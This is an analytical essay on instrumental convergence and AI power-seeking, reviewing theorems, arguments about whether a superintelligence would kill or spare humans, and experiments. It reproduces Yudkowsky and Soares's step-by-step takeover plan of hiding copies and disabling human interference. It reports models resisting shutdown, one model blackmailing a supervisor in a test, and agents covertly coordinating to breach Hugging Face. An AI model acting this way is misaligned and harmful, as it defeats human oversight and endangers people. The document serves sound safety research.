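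One could try to fill the gap by arguing that an agent needs to take people's resources to keep its options open. Thorstad replies that an agent can value options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe, and that disempowering people might remove some options, since there would be fewer agents to interact with. One could also point out that the agents in the theorems seek power, but in the paper's sense this means only that they put themselves in a better position to achieve their goals, whatever those are. For example, an agent that wants to save the whales seeks power in this sense when it raises money for a boat.

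This objection is right about the theorems, but avoiding shutdown isn't harmless. People rely on being able to switch off a machine that misbehaves, so an agent that resists shutdown is already in conflict with them. The theorems can't determine how much harm it would do to win that conflict, because that depends on what else it values.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent acts on the goals it has, not on shuffled versions of them. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the road at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. If we assigned these four values to the four acts at random, a crime would be his best option three times in four, the same proportion that favours the room over shutdown. But nobody would conclude that he is lucky not to be a criminal, because his values come from his upbringing and moral understanding. Adding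 more crimes to the list wouldn't make him more likely to commit one.

Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this. They allow in a footnote that some versions of a reward function may be more likely to occur than others, and they acknowledge that designers usually try to choose a good one. They reply that it may be hard to find versions that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. They may be right, but we can't show this by counting versions, because the difficulty depends on how people train the system.

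### An agent with random desires

The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligence would have random desires, and asks what would follow. His imaginary superintelligence, Sia, has desires about whole histories of the world rather than separate states. How much she wants one history is independent of how much she wants any other, and no history is favored in advance.

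If Sia makes only one choice, she is exactly as likely to prefer one act to another as the reverse, so she would be equally likely to go either way on a shutdown decision of this kind. When Sia has several acts to choose from, or more decisions to make later, Gallow finds three biases.

She tends to leave less to chance. She values an act with an uncertain result at the average value of the histories it could lead to, weighted by their probabilities, and averages are rarely extreme. If her desires follow a bell curve and the value of a history that is certain to result has a standard deviation of 1, the value of a coin toss between two histories has a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71. Among three or more acts, the coin toss is therefore less likely to be the best or the worst than an act with a certain result.

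She tends to keep her desires. Suppose that if she changes them, she will later choose one particular prize, and if she keeps them, she can choose whichever of two other prizes she now prefers. If the values she now places on the three prizes are random and come from the same distribution, keeping her desires gets her the more valuable prize two times in three.

Sia also prefers acts that lead to more choices. If somebody offers her one of ten prizes each day and the game ends when she accepts, she takes the first only if she likes it more than the other nine, which happens one time in ten. This resembles the result about the corridor, but Gallow shows that it doesn't amount to a desire for survival. In one example, Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. If she chooses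 a complete plan at the start, she will probably play, because most possible plans begin that way.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, technology, resources or greater intelligence. He also doubts that the biases he does find would lead Sia to get rid of people, because a world without them might give her fewer decisions to make, and their resistance could make the attempt unpredictable. An act that is more likely than the alternatives can also still be very unlikely. For example, people asked to name a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500 million than 456,034, but hardly anyone will say either.

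### The objection about getting into a better position

A reader of Gallow's draft commented that his models leave out the actions instrumental convergence is about, those that put an agent in a better position later. The reader suggests a world described by 1,000 numbers, which an agent has a million turns to change. If the agent spends early turns gaining resources or improving its technology, it will have more control over the numbers later, so the reader expects most agents with random goals to begin that way.

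Gallow replied that under his assumptions, an agent that plans everything at the start is equally likely to prefer either of two complete plans. He thought two biases would conflict for plans that involve gaining power. An early step such as improving technology might lead to more possible plans, which would favour it, but its results might be less predictable, which would count against it. He didn't know which effect would be larger.

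The reader accepted the point about pairs of plans, but answered that nearly all of the best plans could still begin with improving technology. Comparing plans two at a time doesn't tell us how the best plan starts. The reader also proposed a simpler version in which everything is predictable and the number of available actions never changes, so neither bias applies. In this version, the agent can normally change one number by 0.01 per turn, but after a turn spent improving its technology, it can change one by 0.1.

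The answer to that version depends on how we draw Sia's desires, as the reader partly concedes. If her desires for different histories are independent, improving technology has no advantage, because it leads to exactly as many histories as any other first action. If she values similar worlds similarly, improving technology has a large advantage, because it lets her reach distant worlds that might be much better than anything nearby. Other readers point out that an agent probably should value similar worlds similarly, since one that likes a world with a million paperclips will presumably also like a world with a million and one.

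The independence assumption also caused the trouble in Dreamland. Once the agent valued similar dreams similarly, the number of possible dreams no longer led it to go there. Dropping independence therefore makes simple counts of options less reliable, but it strengthens the ordinary case for technology and resources. The reader's objection seems right to that extent, and Gallow's failure to find a bias towards technology is weak evidence that there isn't one.

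### Four ways to have more power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) partly defends instrumental convergence. He considers an agent that chooses whatever has the greatest expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Its goals are random in the weak sense that no outcome is more likely than another to be the one it wants, no set of goals is impossible, and it cares about something. He doesn't assume that its desires for different outcomes are independent.

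Tarsney defines a position as giving an agent more power if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of lotteries. A lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. He makes "wider" precise in four ways. In the table, L(X) is the set of lotteries available in position X, π is a relabelling of the outcomes, and ⊂ means the first set is only part of the second.

| Definition | X gives more power than Y if | Random agent choosing between X and Y |
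|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | L(Y) ⊂ L(X) | More likely to choose X |
| Interiority | L(Y) lies inside L(X) without touching its edge | Almost certain to choose X |
| Permuted inclusion | π(L(Y)) ⊂ L(X) | At least as likely to choose X |
| Permuted interiority | π(L(Y)) lies inside L(X) without touching its edge | More likely to choose X |

Interiority is the most demanding definition. Suppose there are three outcomes. In position Y, the agent can give any one of them a 50% chance and the others 25% each. In position X, it can give any one 60% and the others 20% each. X is better for any agent that prefers some outcomes to others, so nearly every agent chooses it, and might even take a risk to get it. An agent that values only one outcome would accept up to a one-in-six chance of ending up with nothing to get from Y to X, because 5/6 × 60% is 50%.

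Permuted inclusion is much weaker, because the extra options may be useless. Tarsney describes a choice between going up and going down. Going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down lets the agent choose between two lotteries, both of which make outcome 2 more likely than outcome 1 and keep outcome 3 at 1/6. An agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 goes up, and one with the opposite preference goes down. The two preferences are equally likely, so the extra option doesn't make going down more likely than going up.

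The proofs for the first two definitions don't rely on shuffling the agent's goals, so they avoid much of the trouble with Dreamland. Neither definition ranks Dreamland against the room, since each place offers outcomes that the other doesn't. But both help explain why an agent might avoid shutdown. Once an agent is off, it has no choices left and faces a single lottery over what happens next. If it stays on, Tarsney suggests, it could usually get the same lottery by doing nothing, and it has other options as well.

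He admits that this is a slight idealisation. People may treat an idle machine differently from one that is switched off, for example by spending money to guard it. And an agent that wanted to be off couldn't get what it wanted by sitting still. The argument also assumes that the agent gives up nothing by staying on. If it had to fight its operators to survive, it could no longer reach every outcome that shutdown allows, such as a world in which nobody had to fight.

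### Why power often can't be ranked

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so inclusion and interiority rarely rank them. The two permuted definitions rank some of these choices but leave many pairs of positions unranked. Tarsney proves that no other definition could rank every pair and still predict what random agents will tend to do.

His proof uses two kinds of power. With ten possible outcomes, an agent in one position can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine with a probability of 1/9 each. In the other position, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving the other nine at 1/12 each.

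An agent that is easy to please, and finds nine outcomes perfect and one worthless, wants to rule out the worthless one. That gives it an expected utility of 1, while making a perfect outcome more likely gives it only 11/12. An agent that is hard to please, and finds one outcome perfect and nine worthless, wants to make the perfect one more likely. That gives it 1/4, while ruling out a worthless outcome gives it only 1/9. Ranking one position as more powerful than the other would not predict both agents' choices, so we need to know roughly what kind of goals an agent has to predict which sort of power it will want.

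### When nearly absolute power is within reach

The problem mostly disappears if one of the options is absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent, whether easy or hard to please, could be in a better position. Absolute power may be impossible, but something close to it would be nearly as attractive. He therefore thinks instrumental convergence predicts much more about AI systems that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power than about systems in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't get close to it.

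Even so, agents will differ in how much they would risk. Suppose absolute power is worth 1 to an agent, a failed attempt is worth 0 and carrying on as before is worth v. Trying is worthwhile when the chance of success, p, is greater than v. In the last example, the agent that was hard to please could get 1/4 by raising its favourite outcome, so it would try for absolute power if its chance of success were above 25%. The agent that was easy to please could already get everything it wanted by ruling out the worst outcome, so it would never try.

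In this formula, motive depends on ability. The agent that is hard to please has no reason to try if its chance of success is 1%, but it does if greater capability raises that chance to 30%, even though its goal is the same. Motive also depends on v, since an agent that already gets most of what it wants has little to gain.

An agent can gain power without people losing any. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but each would give way to anyone who suggested something else, so each has absolute power over the toppings. Agents have reason to fight over power when they want different things and won't give way, so the danger again depends on what the AI wants.

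### Random goals and trained ones

Tarsney says he hasn't argued that real AI systems will have random goals or anything like them. Turner and colleagues suggest random goals as a starting point for someone with no other information, but people who train an AI do have other information. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about designers, so the most we learn from them is that designers should use some judgement. A reader of Gallow's draft goes further, arguing that any probabilities that don't come from the actual training process are arbitrary.

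This is a strong objection to using "three times in four" as a forecast. A quarter of the random agents in the corridor want to be shut down more than anything else, and no company would sell an assistant like that. Random agents also care no more about people than about anything else, whereas developers try to train their systems to treat people well and can reject the ones that obviously don't.

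But trained goals aren't necessarily safer than random ones. Companies want systems that finish their work, and a system can't finish if somebody switches it off halfway. The coffee robot would avoid shutdown every time, rather than three times in four. Training for long tasks could therefore make resistance to shutdown more common than it would be with random goals. Training a system to stop when people tell it to could make that resistance much less common.

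We also can't infer a system's goals from the rewards its developers used. Thorstad distinguishes what training rewards from what a system learns to aim for, which may be more complicated or may not be a single goal. He uses this distinction to argue that the simple agents in the theorems are poor models of advanced AI. We can't learn from the theorems which goals training produces, so experiments that give real models a chance to avoid shutdown are better evidence than a count of possible goals.

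## Killing, trading or ignoring: what a powerful AI would do about humans

An AI that wanted power, for whatever reason, would have to decide what to do about eight billion people, and killing them is only one option.

We can't predict whether a powerful AI would kill humans, trade with them or ignore them just from knowing that its goals conflict with theirs. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc compares AI systems with countries. Countries plan for the long term, favour some people over others and sometimes fight, but nobody would conclude from this alone that they will destroy humanity. A convincing argument would have to explain how they could do it, for example by pointing to nuclear weapons and leaders who might use them. Svarc thinks the argument about AI needs a similar mechanism and, like Thorstad, doesn't think the usefulness of power provides one.

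### Three reasons to kill

The most direct reason for an AI to kill people is that they could switch it off or, as Soares fears, build a rival. But the AI would only need to make them unable to do either, and people without advanced computers can't build a superintelligence.

People also use things the AI might want, such as land, electricity and metal. It could take these without aiming to hurt anyone, but people who lose their farmland starve. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares answers the objection that humans haven't killed all the cows by pointing out that the number of horses fell dramatically after the invention of the car. Christiano replies that the argument should be quantified, and guesses that killing people would increase an AI's resources by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. That is plausible for an AI that can reach other stars, but one still confined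 to the Earth would gain much more, because human farms and power stations are a large part of everything it could use.

The AI's own projects could also make the Earth unliveable, as in Christiano's scenario of runaway industrial growth. An AI could avoid this by building more slowly, but Christiano says the length of the delay is complicated to work out.

### What the AI would do first

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online material for their book, imagine the priorities of a new superintelligence that doesn't care about people. Roughly in order, it would:

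1. Avoid doing anything that might make people suspicious enough to shut it down.
2. Get a copy of itself running out of their sight, then hide more copies in places nobody would look, such as a solar-powered trailer in a desert.
3. Build its own factories and supply chains, perhaps by hiring people for small jobs that seem harmless on their own.
4. Defend these well enough that people couldn't shut them down even if they found some of them.
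5. Take away people's ability to interfere, for example by making sure they can't set off nuclear weapons nearby.
6. Become much more powerful by improving itself, inventing technology and gathering resources.

The AI would also want to stop people from building rivals. It wouldn't control when another company finished a superintelligence, so Yudkowsky and Soares think it might have to act before it was ready.

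On Yudkowsky and Soares's list, killing everyone would be one way to carry out the fifth step and to prevent rivals, rather than a separate item. They say the AI could instead gain such a strong position that no later superintelligence could even slightly inconvenience it, but that this may be impossible if some attacks always take a lot of resources to defend against. On their account, the AI would normally destroy humanity fairly late, after it could manage without people, though a close race with a rival could make it act sooner.

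Yudkowsky and Soares present the list as an exercise in taking the AI's point of view, and it assumes the AI is indifferent to people and able to hide. The third step looks hardest to hide, because somebody has to sell the AI land and machinery. If its factories depend on new inventions, it may also have to wait months or years for physical experiments.

### An AI that still needs people

Until the AI had its own factories and robots, killing everyone would also destroy the AI, because it would need people to mine the metal for its chips, repair the power lines and replace worn-out parts.

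*Instrumental Convergence and human extinction*, a forum post, argues that an AI that wanted to survive would protect people, perhaps by preventing nuclear wars and the release of engineered viruses. The post compares this to farmers looking after cattle. A reader replies that farmers kill male chicks at birth because they can't lay eggs, and that an AI might similarly keep only the people who were useful to it. Another reader points out that people would lose this protection once the AI no longer needed them.

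Both replies seem right, but an AI might need a lot of people for a long time. Engineers who repair power stations depend on farmers, doctors and teachers, so the AI couldn't keep just a few thousand technicians. Its dependence would give people time to notice what it was doing, but would also give it a reason to become independent, as in the third step on Yudkowsky and Soares's list.

### A war that neither side wants

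An AI that no longer needed people might still leave them alone if fighting them was dangerous. Salib and Goldstein (2026) model this situation as a game in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. Their AI is moderately powerful, meaning people can't reliably control it but it could lose a war against them.

Each side can attack or ignore the other. People might attack by shutting the AI down or retraining it, for example, while the AI would attack by stopping people from pursuing their goals. A side that attacks tries to disable the other permanently, because a weaker attack would invite revenge. In the table, the AI's payoff comes first.

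| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. So whatever humans do, the AI does better by attacking, and the same is true for humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if they had ignored each other. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein chose the numbers for illustration, and only their order matters for this result.

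A peace treaty wouldn't prevent conflict, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to punish the winner. Giving the AI a legal right not to be switched off doesn't reliably work either. In one version of the game, humans make the AI work for them but treat it well enough that it gets 1,500 and they get 3,500. The AI obeys, since rebelling would bring it only 1,000. But if a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there wouldn't be enough to satisfy both sides, because the AI would need more than 1,000 to obey and humans would need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to ignoring the AI.

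### How small deals could keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. A court could enforce a deal of this size, and the two sides could make another afterwards.

In the model, each side gains 3 from every deal. After 1,667 deals, each has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained from a successful attack. This works even if neither side likes the other. Salib and Goldstein support the idea with evidence about people, such as a trial in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. The trial is some evidence that trade discourages violence, but the investors were not deciding whether to replace the people they traded with.

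The calculation treats a deal in the distant future as equal in value to one today. Salib and Goldstein say that dropping this assumption would generally just mean that more deals were needed, but that is true only if each deal is worth very slightly less than the one before. If each is worth 0.1% less, even an endless series adds up to only 3 / 0.001, or 3,000, so trade is never worth as much as attacking. For trade to be worth more, the drop has to be less than 0.06% per deal. The discount would matter little if the two sides made millions of deals a day, but a lot if the AI was in a hurry.

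Trust is a bigger problem. Even when trade is worth more than a successful attack, a side that expects the other to attack should attack too. Let T be the total value of trade and q the chance that the other side attacks. Trading is better when:

(1 − q)T > 5,000(1 − q) + 1,000q

If T is 5,001, attacking becomes the better choice once a side thinks there is just over a 0.1% chance that the other will attack. If T is 6,000, each side can tolerate a 50% chance of attack, and if T is 10,000, it can tolerate 83%. Trade therefore has to be worth much more than a successful attack to keep the peace between two sides that distrust each other. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights before AI systems become dangerous, when doing so would require a sacrifice from people and would show that they meant to cooperate.

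The payoffs would also change as the AI got stronger. In another example, a war destroys 20% of all resources and each side is equally likely to win, so each expects to end up with 40%. Both would prefer any deal that gives them more than that. If the AI's chance of winning rises to 99%, it expects 79.2% from a war, so it would reject a deal that left people more than 20.8%. If the AI is 99.9% sure to win a war that would destroy only 0.1%, people can keep at most about 0.2%. There is still a deal that both sides prefer to war, but it may not leave people with enough land to feed themselves.

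People could foresee this. Salib and Goldstein warn that a side that is losing its lead has a reason to attack while it can still win. An AI that understood this would have another reason to hide how fast it was improving.

### The trader and the land under him

The model assumes that people will always have something to sell. Economists' standard argument is that even an AI that was better than people at everything could have reason to trade with them, because trade depends on comparative advantage. One side has a comparative advantage in making something if it gives up less of something else to make it than the other side would.

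Suppose a man and an AI each own a plot of land, and the plots are the same size. In a day, the man can make 2 brackets or 1 motor on his plot, and the AI can make 200 brackets or 400 motors on its own.

| Daily output of one plot | Brackets | Motors | Motors given up per bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| AI | 200 | 400 | 2 |

The AI is a hundred times as good at making brackets, but it gives up 2 motors for every bracket it makes. Suppose the man makes 2 brackets and sells them to the AI for 2 motors. If he had made motors instead, he would have only 1. The AI would have given up 4 motors to make the brackets itself, so it is 2 motors better off. As long as he keeps his land, both gain from trading.

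But if the AI takes the land, it can make another 400 motors a day. Trading with him was worth 2 motors a day, so the AI gains 398 by getting rid of him. Comparative advantage explains why two parties gain from trading what they have, but not why the stronger party should let the weaker one have anything. Yudkowsky makes this objection in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, with two historical examples. Europeans didn't always find it more profitable to trade with Native Americans than to take their land. And after cars arrived, it wasn't always worth paying for the hay that kept a horse alive.

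A third possibility is that the AI rents the land. It might offer the man 10 motors a day, five times what he earned from his brackets, and still make 390 for itself. Stealing the land would then save it only 10 motors a day. Suppose the AI is planning for the next 1,000 days and would lose property worth 100 million motors if a theft failed. If its only alternative is to buy his brackets, it should steal the land when the chance of failure is below about 0.4%, but if it can rent, it should steal only when that chance is below 0.01%. Reliable property rights would therefore make theft much less tempting, though they wouldn't deter an AI that was certain to get away with it. The man would also still need somewhere to live and something to eat after renting out his land.

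Salib and Goldstein accept that trade doesn't always protect people. Whether it does depends on what the AI is short of. If it is short of computer chips, it gains by paying people to look after its machines, because people don't run on chips and their work frees the AI's chips for something more valuable. If it is short of energy, people compete with it just by staying alive. Salib and Goldstein say it would then want to seize the world's power supply and let humans "starve in the dark". They hope that a very capable AI would solve its energy problem, for instance by building fusion reactors, and run short of chips instead.

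### Seventy-seven dollars of sunlight

Yudkowsky disagrees with people who say that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. He doubts that an AI would ever have enough energy. A superintelligence might build a Dyson shell, a structure around the Sun that collects all its light. Leaving a hole so that sunlight could reach the Earth would mean giving up about 0.000000045% of the energy it collects. The same share of the $170 billion that Bernard Arnault, the luxury goods billionaire, had when Yudkowsky was writing is $77. Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he can afford to, and Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence wouldn't spare the sunlight just because it has plenty.

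People might offer the superintelligence something in exchange for the sunlight. Yudkowsky compares this to trying to sell Arnault an Oreo cookie for $77. Even if Arnault would enjoy the cookie that much, he can buy one cheaply elsewhere. Similarly, the superintelligence would have reason to trade only if people could use the sunlight to make something that it couldn't make better itself.

An AI might also be content with a few gigawatts and ignore the rest of the Sun's energy. Yudkowsky replies that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. Companies make more money from systems that work hard on difficult problems, so they will keep building those. That is a good reason to expect some ambitious AI systems, but a system can work hard on an assigned task without wanting to use all the Sun's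 energy.

The argument about sunlight depends on the AI not caring about people at all, as Yudkowsky says. Arnault could easily spend $77 on something he wanted. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so keeping everyone alive might take as little as 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If the AI cared about people even slightly, their survival wouldn't depend on the solar system being large.

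Christiano thinks a powerful AI might well care a little about humans. He says humans would collectively spend far more than a millionth of their resources on protecting whatever weaker creatures existed, although cows get only a small part of that. An AI that learned from human writing could pick up some of this concern, and even a trillionth of its resources might be enough. Soares agrees that people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if the AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying their preferences in exactly the right way. But he thinks "kindness" could mean many things to an AI, many of which would do existing people no good, much as somebody who loves dogs may breed them into shapes that can hardly breathe.

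The disagreement is about what training makes an AI care about, so the size of the Sun can't settle it. Yudkowsky's analogy is convincing about an AI with no interest in people, but it is weaker evidence about one whose developers train it on human writing and reward it for helping people. For such an AI, human survival isn't a random item among the billions of things it could do with a tiny share of its resources.

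### As the AI pulls ahead

An AI's reasons for killing people and its reasons for sparing them change at different times. The table compares an AI that people could still defeat with one they couldn't.

| Consideration | People could still win | People have no chance |
|---|---|---|
| People could switch the AI off | A strong reason to disable them, but a failed attempt could be fatal | No longer matters |
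| People could build a rival | Urgent, and the AI doesn't control the timing | Matters until the AI controls all the computers or can defeat any rival |
| People use resources it wants | It can't safely take them | It can take them easily, but may have far more elsewhere |
| Its projects could ruin the Earth | The projects are small enough for people to stop | The projects may be enormous, and only the AI can stop them |
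| It needs human workers | Protects many people | Ends when machines can do the work |
| It could lose a war | A strong reason for peace | No longer matters |
| It gains from trade | Helps to keep the peace | Helps only if people don't use what the AI is short of |
| Sparing people has a cost | May be a large part of what the AI has | Tiny compared with what it could reach in space |

The most dangerous time may therefore be when the AI can manage without people but they could still hurt it. Before then it needs them, and later it has little to fear from them, and their survival depends mainly on whether it cares about them slightly or not at all. Tarsney's result about near-absolute power applies here, since an AI close to complete control has more to gain from the last step than one far from it.

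An AI might pass through the middle stage very quickly or spend decades there. A slow transition would give people and AI systems more time to make deals, and both sides would have reasons to keep them. But it would also give people more time to become frightened and attack first.

### How many people would die

Christiano puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, and criticises Soares for explaining badly why the chance is closer to 50% than 1%. Christiano's estimate includes cases where the AI cares what happens to people but wants something for them that they wouldn't survive.

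In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt expects a large fraction of people to die if misaligned AI systems take over, but thinks human extinction is unlikely. He warns that the topic is very speculative and that he put little effort into the notes. One response to Greenblatt puts the expected death toll from a takeover much higher, at about 89% of people.

An average like this can hide the difference between mass death and extinction. An average of 50% killed could mean an even chance that a takeover kills everyone or no one, or a certainty that it kills exactly half of people and humanity survives. The forecasters have no past takeovers to base their estimates on, so the figures mostly reflect how likely they think an AI is to care slightly about people, and how many people they expect it to kill before it considers itself safe.

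Greenblatt doesn't think people should usually act differently if they expect an AI takeover to kill 25% of humanity rather than 90%. That seems right for somebody deciding how hard to work on preventing a takeover, since both outcomes are terrible and people lose control of their future either way. The difference could matter more to a government planning for a war it might lose. Salib and Goldstein suggest in a footnote that people could build a "dead hand", a system that would automatically destroy resources the AI valued if the AI took over. This might deter an AI that was unsure of winning. But it would also give an AI that would otherwise have left people alone a reason to disable them first, and if the system went off, it could also destroy things survivors needed.

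## What AI systems have sought in experiments and in the incidents of 2026

How a powerful AI would treat people depends on its goals, and almost every AI in the argument so far has been imaginary. But researchers can also test real language models by giving them opportunities to resist shutdown, deceive people or take resources. They judge a model's motives by its actions and its chain of thought, the notes it writes while working out what to do next. These notes can be incomplete, so a written reason is useful evidence of a motive but not proof.

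### One model at 16 stages of training

If almost any goal gives an agent a reason to seek power, rewarding a model for reaching goals might make it seek power more. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested this on OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small language model whose developers released copies from many points in its training. They first trained the model to imitate example answers, then to favour better answers over worse ones, and finally rewarded it for solving problems whose answers a program could check, such as maths and coding exercises.

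Alparslan and colleagues gave 16 of these copies the same 76 tasks from the InstrumentalEval benchmark. The tasks test for behaviour such as evading shutdown, hacking, self-replication and pretending to be aligned. GPT-4o scored every response from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as instrumental behaviour.

| Point in training | Tasks with instrumental behaviour | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| After imitating examples | 19 of 76 | 25% |
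| After learning to favour better answers | 29 of 76 | 38% |
| 200 steps into the checked problems | 35 of 76 | 46% |
| 800 steps in | 17 of 76 | 22% |
| Finished model | 9 of 76 | 12% |

The rate rose at first, then fell to less than half its starting value. In a larger model from the same family, which the researchers tested only near the beginning and at the end, the rate also fell, from 36% to 22%.

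Of the benchmark's 76 prompts, 41 describe the behaviour in harmful terms, so the benchmark might measure how a model reacts to sinister wording. The researchers labelled how each prompt framed its scenario and found that differences in framing explained only about 15% of the variation in scores. The fall also remained after they statistically removed the effect of harmful wording.

The fall depends heavily on GPT-4o's judgement, which is a bigger problem. When a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored the same responses, the two judges agreed on only 55% of them at the peak, little better than a coin toss. They agreed on 88% of the finished model's responses, but a judge that found nothing wrong with any response would have agreed with GPT-4o just as often.

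The benchmark also measures what a model writes about a situation, and a model that describes how it would avoid shutdown might never do it. Money or a longer life would do little to help a model solve short maths problems, so training on projects that take weeks could have a different effect. The experiment is still some evidence against the prediction that any training towards a goal makes a model seek power.

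### Shutdown in the middle of a maths test

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes an experiment in which models could act rather than just write. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

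But the models had been told to finish the problems, and nobody had told them that shutdown mattered more. Schlatter and colleagues tested whether this explained the resistance by adding an instruction to allow shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to shut down even if this interrupted its task reduced it to 67%, and telling it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced it to 2%.

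A team at Google DeepMind then explained to three models exactly how to comply, and the resistance fell to zero. It stayed at zero even when the team told the models that they were about to be wiped and replaced by a more capable system.

These models behaved more like the robot that fetches coffee than like a model with a strong desire to survive, which should have resisted most when it faced permanent deletion. They avoided shutdown when it would leave their task unfinished but, unlike the robot, gave way once someone made it clear that obeying mattered more than finishing.

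Thorstad doesn't think the experiment is strong evidence about catastrophe. It was one study of one task, none of the models could do any significant harm, and only Grok 4 kept resisting after the instructions became clearer. He is right that it offers little support for the claim that agents would pursue power until humanity lost control. But under the original instructions, two other leading models had resisted about as often as Grok 4. Precise instructions work only if somebody has foreseen the conflict, and people often give unclear ones.

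He also describes a test by Anthropic in which Claude 4 could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. This is much closer to the behaviour people fear, since the model tried to harm someone to keep running. But the scenario supplied both the threat of shutdown and the means of blackmail, so the test can't show how often a model would do this in ordinary work.

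Models have also acted to preserve one another, in University of California research described by Fortune (2026). The researchers suggest that the models may be copying how people protect those they care about, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. Either explanation would differ from instrumental convergence, which gives an AI reason to save another only if that helps it achieve its own goal.

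### Agents that could starve

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) tested eight models as agents in a simulated world, a grid of 30 by 30 squares. An agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still, and it died when it ran out. Agents could collect energy, share it, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The researchers described the world and the possible actions to the agents but didn't tell them to survive.

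In one test, two agents started side by side with 20 units each and no food anywhere. The researchers repeated the test with a prompt that described the world as a game. In another test, they told an agent to fetch treasure by a route that crossed lethal poison.

| Model | Attacked the other agent | Attacked when the prompt called it a game | Obeyed the order to cross the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
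| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 83% |

These percentages are less precise than they look. The averages and spreads in the paper are consistent with six trials per model, in which case GPT-4o's 83% would be five attacks out of six. Masumori and Ikegami associate aggression with stronger models, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked.

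The game prompt helps to test whether the agents were just playing a role. GPT-4o attacked much less often when the prompt presented the situation as a game, so its behaviour was hardly a fixed instinct. But this doesn't settle what caused the behaviour, because an agent that took the danger seriously might also become less aggressive after learning that the danger wasn't real.

The poison test has a different weakness, which is that an agent may have refused to cross because it recognised that a dead agent can't deliver treasure. The danger clearly made a difference, since seven of the eight models always obeyed when the route was safe. But agents that crossed the poison got only about half as far as they did on the safe route, apparently because they died on the way. A better test would let the agent deliver the treasure and die afterwards, so that it had to choose between the task and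 its life.

The agents in the starvation test had no task that death would interrupt, so the instrumental argument doesn't explain why GPT-4o attacked. Masumori and Ikegami think models learned survival habits from their training text. This is a problem for LeCun and Zador's argument that AI systems have no survival instinct because they didn't evolve, since a model could learn to imitate the instinct from people. A model could also learn generosity this way, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of its starvation trials.

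### The attack on Hugging Face

Nobody outside these experiments was at risk. But in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done and why. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

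OpenAI was running a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym, using tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately. Some could run for days. Each had to break into a particular program using a particular flaw. According to Shivam, in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to measure what the models could do. The designers of ExploitGym hadn't meant to set impossible tasks, but they estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into in the intended way.

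Many agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat and found that they could leave each other messages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over the next few days, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They gained access to private code and database records. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

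### What the agents were looking for

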